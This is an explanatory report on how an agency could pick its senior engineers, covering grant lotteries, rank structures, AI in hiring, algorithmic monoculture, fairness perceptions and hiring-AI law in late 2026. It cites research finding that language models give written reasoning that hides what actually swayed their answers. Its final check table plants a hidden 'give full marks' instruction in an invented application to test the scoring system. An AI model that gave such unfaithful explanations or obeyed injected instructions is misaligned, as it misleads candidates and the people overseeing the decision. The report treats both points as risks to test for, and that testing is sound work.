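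Nobody yet knows whether the research is as good. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because three years were too few to judge grants that last up to two years. Wang offers indirect evidence from 10,625 papers that a computer science conference rejected. He used reviewers' average scores to pick the papers that would have got in if the conference had accepted 10 per cent more papers each year. Those papers later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than a random draw from the rejected papers. So scores contain useful information even for rejected papers, and a lottery over a wide pool discards it. But citations are a rough measure of quality, and Wang could find no citation record for about three in ten of the papers.

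Wang also tested the reasoning behind the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer rescue a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. Papers with one unusually keen reviewer did about as well as a random draw after he controlled for their average score. If one member of the agency's panel loves a candidate and the others don't, the director has little reason to overrule the majority.

### How many levels a hierarchy should have

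Apart from choosing who rises, the director can change how many levels there are to rise through. Xiao (2025), in *Allocating Positional Goods*, analyses this with a model of an organiser who offers standing in return for effort. It has four main assumptions:

- The group is very large, and a member's standing equals the share of the group below them plus half the share on their own level. If everyone is on one level, each has a standing of one half.
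- Members differ in how much effort standing is worth to them. Each knows their own figure, but the organiser knows only how the figures are distributed.
- Effort alone decides who rises, without any luck.
- Anyone the organiser excludes has no standing at all.

Suppose the highest possible standing is worth 120 hours of effort to the keenest member and nothing to the least keen, with the others spread evenly between them. Xiao's formulas then give these averages, in hours, for each member of the original group.

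| Arrangement | Effort the organiser gets | What members gain, minus their effort |
|---|---|---|
| One level for everyone | 0 | 30 |
| Two levels, with the keener half on top | 15 | 22.5 |
| Everyone ranked | 20 | 20 |
| Everyone ranked, but the less keen half excluded | 25 | 10 |

Adding levels gets the organiser more effort but leaves the members worse off. Exclusion benefits the organiser here because the less keen half were working only 5 hours each on average, while the threat of exclusion makes each of the others work 15 hours more. It may not help the organiser if even the least keen would work hard just to belong, because their effort would be lost. If each hour of effort is also worth an hour to the organiser, the total benefit is the sum of the two columns. That total is highest, at 40, when everyone is ranked and no one is excluded.

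Whether members prefer a single level depends on how alike they are. Xiao shows that when hardly anyone is far above the rest, members do best on average with one level or a random assignment. When a few are extremely able or keen, a full ranking is better on average, because those few gain more than the rest lose. AI would therefore strengthen the case for fewer ranks if it made members more alike, but for more ranks if it helped the strongest engineers most.

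The agency has only 40 engineers, and luck affects who rises, so the director can use the model to judge whether to have more or fewer grades, but not to set an exact number. The best choice also depends on how people feel about ties. A single level is always best for the members if sharing a level feels as good as being ahead, and a full ranking is best if sharing feels as bad as being behind. Before merging the agency's grades, the director should ask the engineers how they would feel about sharing one.

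## Deciding whether an AI system may choose who gets the role

Whether the agency picks its heads on merit or draws lots among the strongest candidates, somebody has to read the applications and apply the rule. An AI system could do much of that work. But selection involves five separate jobs, and a system could take on some of them without the others:

1. Setting the rule, which means deciding what a head has to be good at and how much each ability counts.
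2. Scoring the candidates.
3. Making the choice.
4. Explaining the choice, especially to the candidates who lost.
5. Answering for the choice if it turns out to be unfair or mistaken.

### What AI already does in hiring, admissions and promotion

Organisations mostly use AI to score applicants. Many surveys have found that more than 80 per cent of American employers use AI tools in hiring, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Typical tools compare a CV with a job advert or rank applicants. Others score interview answers that candidates submit online without meeting an interviewer, a practice that *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) calls widespread.

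Some universities do something similar. Virginia Tech used to have two people score each applicant's essays. In the 2025–26 admissions round it replaced one of them with an AI system, and another person steps in if the two scores differ by more than 2 points out of 12.

The evidence on promotion is thinner. In 2025 the careers website Resume Builder polled 1,342 American managers. About six in ten used AI in decisions about their staff, and 77 per cent of those used it for promotions. More than a fifth said they often let it make the final decision. The poll was online and Resume Builder sells career services, so the figures deserve some suspicion, but they would be high even if halved.

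An AI system can also end up making the choice without anyone deciding that it should. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of guidance on EU law, describes a public administration that uses AI to match posts with people who have passed an exam. Candidates can appeal, but staff rely on the system's list, so in practice it is decisive. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates, some of them with advice from a simulated AI. People who got no advice, or unbiased advice, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured that group too, up to 90 per cent of the time. A manager who sees the AI's scores before assessing the candidates may simply approve the system's choice.

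### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

The best evidence that AI can improve hiring comes from an experiment in which AI conducted some of the interviews but did not score or choose candidates. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. All the jobs were in entry-level customer service in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). In every group, human recruiters evaluated the interviews, looked at the results of a standardised test and decided whom to hire.

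AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers than human interviews, 18 per cent more people starting work and 17 per cent more people still in the job after 30 days, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would do worse. If 1,000 human interviews led to 100 people starting and 80 staying a month, 1,000 AI interviews would lead to 118 starting and about 94 staying. The share who stayed is almost the same, so the recruiters don't seem to have filled the extra places with weaker candidates.

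A newer version of Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* describes the AI agents as a technology for collecting information. On that reading, the recruiters chose better because the interviews gave them more information. But according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, about 7 per cent of the AI interviews had technical glitches, and recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews.

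Much of the gain would disappear at the agency. The recruitment firm could make more offers when it found more suitable people, but the agency has two head posts however good the interviews are. Its panel has also known most of the twelve candidates for years, so it would learn less from an interview than a recruiter who has never met the applicant would.

### What a machine's score rewards

An AI system that scores written applications may favour machine writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), language models compared CVs written by people with versions written by models, and tended to favour their own versions. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. If 20 in 100 people who wrote their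 own CVs were shortlisted, 25 to 32 in 100 who used the employer's model would be. Simple changes to how the models evaluated CVs cut the bias by more than half.

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues had models and human judges choose between products, scientific papers and films. The models picked the option with a machine-written description more often than people did. The comparison with people allowed for the possibility that a model might prefer machine-written text because it is clearer.

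Cover letters have already lost much of their value as signals of ability. A biased scorer makes them even less useful, because the score then partly depends on which chatbot a candidate uses.

Titles may also influence a system. In his master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of a small model rate the mood of film reviews. He then labelled one copy a senior expert and the other a junior trainee, showed each the other's rating and let both revise. The "junior" moved towards its partner's rating in 59 per cent of trials and the "senior" in 24 per cent. When he paired two models of different ability and gave the weaker one the senior title, both moved about 75 per cent of the time.

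These were small, old models judging films, so the thesis doesn't show how a current system would judge people. It is still a warning for an agency that plans to have several AI agents discuss candidates. If one agent is labelled the chair, the group's agreement may amount to little more than one opinion.

### Asking a chatbot for the best expert

An AI system sometimes selects people without any application or panel. When a journalist asks a chatbot for the leading expert on flood gates, or a recruit asks the agency's system whom to see about cables, the person it names gets attention, which can build a reputation as effectively as a prize.

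*Whose Name Comes Up?* (Barolo et al., 2025) asked six openly available models to recommend physicists and checked the answers against publication records. The models mostly named real scientists, but they favoured senior scientists and under-represented Asian ones. They were less accurate when asked about a particular field or period. Newer systems that search the web probably make fewer factual errors, but they will still find well-documented people more easily than people with little written about them.

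Such recommendations can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two of the agency's engineers know equally much about cables, and its records contain 52 answers by one and 48 by the other. If the system always names the engineer with more answers, then after another 100 questions the records will contain 152 answers by the first and still 48 by the second. The first has become the cable expert without anyone deciding it, so the second has no decision to appeal. The agency could tell the system to name everyone qualified, in an order that changes each time.

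### Whether candidates find it fair

People often think a decision is less fair if an algorithm makes it. *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a larger one with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants judged identical personnel decisions as less fair when they believed an algorithm had made them. They assumed the algorithm had reduced a person to numbers and ignored context, and had therefore used less accurate information.

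Min Kyung Lee (2018) found that people considered an algorithm about as fair as a manager at assigning tasks and scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff.

The applicants in the Philippines seem to have minded less. Nearly four in five of those who could choose picked the AI interviewer, eWeek reports, perhaps because they could get an earlier slot. They also knew, or could reasonably assume, that the AI was only interviewing them and that the firm still employed recruiters. They might still object to an AI that decided who got the job.

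*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of people applying for things like loans and club membership. People were less pleased when an algorithm accepted them than when a human did, but the difference was smaller for rejections. The researchers argue that people find it easier to take credit for an acceptance when it comes from a human, while they can blame a rejection on something else whether a human or an algorithm made it. If this carries over to jobs, letting an AI choose the heads would mostly reduce what the two winners gain.

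A lack of complaints from rejected candidates is weak evidence that a system is fair. Bigman and colleagues (2023) found that people feel less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than at the same discrimination by a person, because they don't think the algorithm is prejudiced. Rejected candidates may therefore complain less about an algorithm even though they lose just as much.

### Ten employers and one model

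A candidate whom one employer's panel wrongly rejects can usually try elsewhere. That protection weakens when many selectors rely on the same model, a situation called monoculture, because they make the same mistakes.

Suppose 1,024 people all apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so we would expect one person to get no offers. If all ten use one model in the same way, they reject the same 512 people. If five share a model and five judge for themselves, we would expect 16 people to get no offers. The employers make 5,120 offers in all three cases, but when they all share one model, half the applicants get ten offers each and the other half get none.

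Even without AI, real employers don't judge independently, because they look at the same degrees and work histories. The true starting point is therefore worse than 1 in 1,024, so AI changes less than the example suggests.

In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that sharing a model can also hurt the employers, even if the model is more accurate than any of their own panels. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model overlooks an outstanding candidate 20 per cent of the time and a human panel 25 per cent. If two employers both use the model, both overlook the candidate 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent if each uses its own panel and the panels err independently. Yet each employer does better by using the model, so competition won't correct the problem.

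Buying AI systems from different suppliers may help less than employers hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of many language models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

The agency can't create a monoculture by using the system to fill two posts. But if three neighbouring agencies use the same system, an engineer it underrates will struggle to get a post at any of them.

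### The arguments for never

One objection to letting an AI system choose is that esteem has to come from someone whose judgement the recipient respects. Hegel described a master who forces a slave to recognise him but gets little from it, because he doesn't respect the slave's opinion. An AI system may correctly name the best engineer of the year, but a winner who wanted colleagues' admiration won't have it yet.

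This is a good argument against letting AI choose the winner of the yearly prize, which is worth little apart from the honour. It is a weaker argument against AI scoring, because a crowd can admire a runner for a time measured by a stopwatch. It has some force against letting AI set the rule, since a group has to decide for itself what it admires. It applies partly to the head posts. A head can use the budget whoever made the appointment, but needs colleagues to cooperate, and they may do so more readily if people they trust made the choice.

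A second objection is that nobody is accountable if an AI system makes the choice. A system can't resign or make amends, so the fifth job has to stay with a person. That person must be able to check the scores and choose differently, or their signature is only a formality. This objection counts heavily against AI making the choice, but only slightly against AI scoring that people can verify.

Explanations are a particular danger here because language models can write persuasive but false ones. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) pushed models towards certain answers, for example by showing them sample questions whose correct option was always A. The models often gave the answer they had been pushed towards, but did not mention this influence in their written reasoning. If an AI has scored an applicant, its explanation of the score may be equally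 unreliable.

The third objection, that one system would rank everyone, has little force within a single agency but is serious across a profession. It applies to setting the rule as well as to scoring candidates. If every employer asks the same chatbot what makes a good head engineer, they will get much the same list, and someone who doesn't fit it will fail everywhere, even if human panels do the scoring. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that arbitrary rejection becomes a serious moral problem when the same arbitrary standard shuts a person out of a wide range of opportunities.

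### The arguments for sometimes

An AI system has no friends on the staff, so it could reduce favouritism, but it can also learn favouritism from past decisions. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's" because most of the CVs it was trained on came from men. The person who instructs the system can also bias it. A director who knows that a friend with tunnel experience has applied could decide to count that experience double. Publishing the rule before applications open prevents this, with or without AI.

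An AI system's consistency is also useful, up to a point. It doesn't get tired, but it may give a different score if someone reorders the files, and it can make the same mistake every time. Suppose three panel members each have a typical error of 10 points, and their errors are independent. Their average has a typical error of about 5.8. Suppose an AI system also has a typical error of 10, made up of a fixed misjudgement of 8 and a random part of 6. Averaging ten runs only reduces its error to 8.2, because every run includes the same misjudgement.

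With AI, appeals could take little time or effort. If a rejected engineer says that the panel forgot the pumping station she repaired, a system can search the records in seconds. But an appeal about judgement has to go to someone who didn't make the original decision, because running the same model again mostly repeats the original opinion.

A machine could run a fair lottery, but a language model is a poor choice because models asked for a random number favour certain numbers. With four candidates left for two posts, there are six possible pairs, so the director can number the pairs and roll a die in front of everyone.

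The table sums up how strongly each argument bears on each job.

| Argument | Setting the rule | Scoring | Choosing | Explaining | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against: esteem has to come from people | Some force | Weak | Strong for the prize, weaker for the posts | Weak | Irrelevant |
| Against: nobody answers for the choice | Strong | Weak if people can check | Strong | Strong if nobody checks the reasons | Decisive |
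| Against: one system ranks everyone | Strong across employers | Strong across employers | Strong across employers | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| For: less favouritism | Weak | Strong after testing | Some force | Weak | Irrelevant |
| For: consistency | Weak | Some force | Weak | Weak | Irrelevant |
| For: cheap appeals | Irrelevant | Strong for factual errors | Weak | Some force | Weak |
| For: honest lotteries | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Strong, but a die will do | Some force, since luck is easy to explain | Irrelevant |
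| **For the head posts** | **People** | **People, with AI as a check** | **People, or a die** | **AI may draft from the panel's notes** | **The director** |

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act classes systems for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk. The main rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same new date and cites missing technical standards as one reason for the delay.

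Once the rules apply, the European Commission's *Article 26* will require an employer to give competent people the authority to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers and candidates about it. Public authorities may use only systems listed in an EU register. The European Commission's *Article 86* also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. White & Case note that the delay covers only one chapter of the Act, and this right is in another, so a European agency should ask its lawyers whether the right already applies.

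Under draft guidelines described in DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a system that heavily influences who advances may still count as high-risk even if a human signs the decision. Checking a professional registration or scheduling interviews is exempt. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. EU data-protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects.

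The United States has no federal law specifically on AI in hiring, but ordinary discrimination law applies. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes the rules in Illinois, Connecticut and New York City, and AI Law Tracker gives the same starting date for the Illinois rules. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) covers what Colorado will require. Colorado's act replaces an earlier one that never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

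| Place | Main requirement | Start |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Independent bias audit every year, and notice to candidates | 5 July 2023 |
| Illinois | No AI use that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions | 1 January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Employers can't use "the AI did it" as a defence against a discrimination claim | 1 October 2026 |
| Colorado | Notice beforehand, and after an adverse decision an explanation within 30 days and a route to human review | 1 January 2027 |
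| California | Duties for businesses covered by the state's privacy law that use automated decisions | 1 January 2027 |

Enforcement may be weak. Mills reports that state auditors judged New York City's enforcement ineffective. In Colorado, individuals can't sue under the new act, and the attorney general plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The rules may not cover informal selection at all. The EU category covers systems *intended* for selecting people, which a general chatbot may not be, and Colorado's definition excludes certain natural-language tools.

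The most important American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and the plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025 federal judge Rita Lin provisionally let applicants join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she allowed most of the newer claims to proceed, including one that the software treats gaps in work history as a sign of disability. Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions or look at protected traits.

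On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse the wider class action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs met the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

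Workday's second point has some force, because an applicant can be rejected many times in a row even if employers don't share a model. Someone with an independent 2 per cent chance at each of 100 jobs has about a 13 per cent chance of getting none of them. But the case also shows how a gap in responsibility can arise. Workday calls itself a vendor that made none of the decisions, while an employer may never have looked at the applicants the software ranked last. Connecticut's rule closes that gap for employers, and Colorado's act would divide liability between developer and employer according to fault.

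### Checks for the two head posts

The director should first ask whether the system is worth the trouble. If three panel members each spend 20 minutes on each of twelve two-page applications for the head posts, they need 12 hours. AI can save at most those 12 hours, and testing it properly will take longer. The same reading for a junior vacancy with 600 applicants would take 600 hours, so the case for AI scoring is much stronger there. For the head posts, the only good reason to use AI is to catch things the panel missed.

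If the director still wants to use the system, the agency should publish the rule, name the person who answers for the result and tell candidates which tasks the system will do. The panel should then score every candidate before it sees the system's scores.

With so few applicants, the agency can't tell whether the system discriminates just by counting who gets through. Suppose four women and eight men apply, and the system shortlists one woman and four men. The women's success rate is half the men's, well below the four-fifths that American regulators use as a warning sign. If the system had shortlisted one more woman, the rates would have been equal. The agency will learn more by scoring the same application twice with only the name changed, and by asking the supplier for results from thousands of applicants.

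| When | Check | Stop using the system if |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Score invented applications again with different names, titles and file order | The top four change |
| Before | Compare an engineer's own text with a chatbot's version of the same facts | The chatbot's version regularly scores higher |
| Before | Hide an instruction to give full marks in an invented application | The score goes up |
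| Before | Give the panel a plainly wrong score in a rehearsal | Nobody questions it |
| During | Compare the panel's scores before and after it sees the system's | Members change their scores without being able to write down a reason |
| After | Ask each panel member to explain the result without the system's text | They can't, or their reasons contradict the explanation candidates received |
| After | Let someone outside the panel hear appeals | The system got a fact wrong and this changed who was appointed |
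| A year later | Ask the engineers privately whether they accept the heads' authority | Many say no and give the system as their reason |

The first four checks can take place before the system's choices affect any real candidate. If the system fails a later check, the director should also reopen the decision, since candidates who were turned down may have lost a post because of the failure. A panel that has kept its own original scores can do this in an afternoon.
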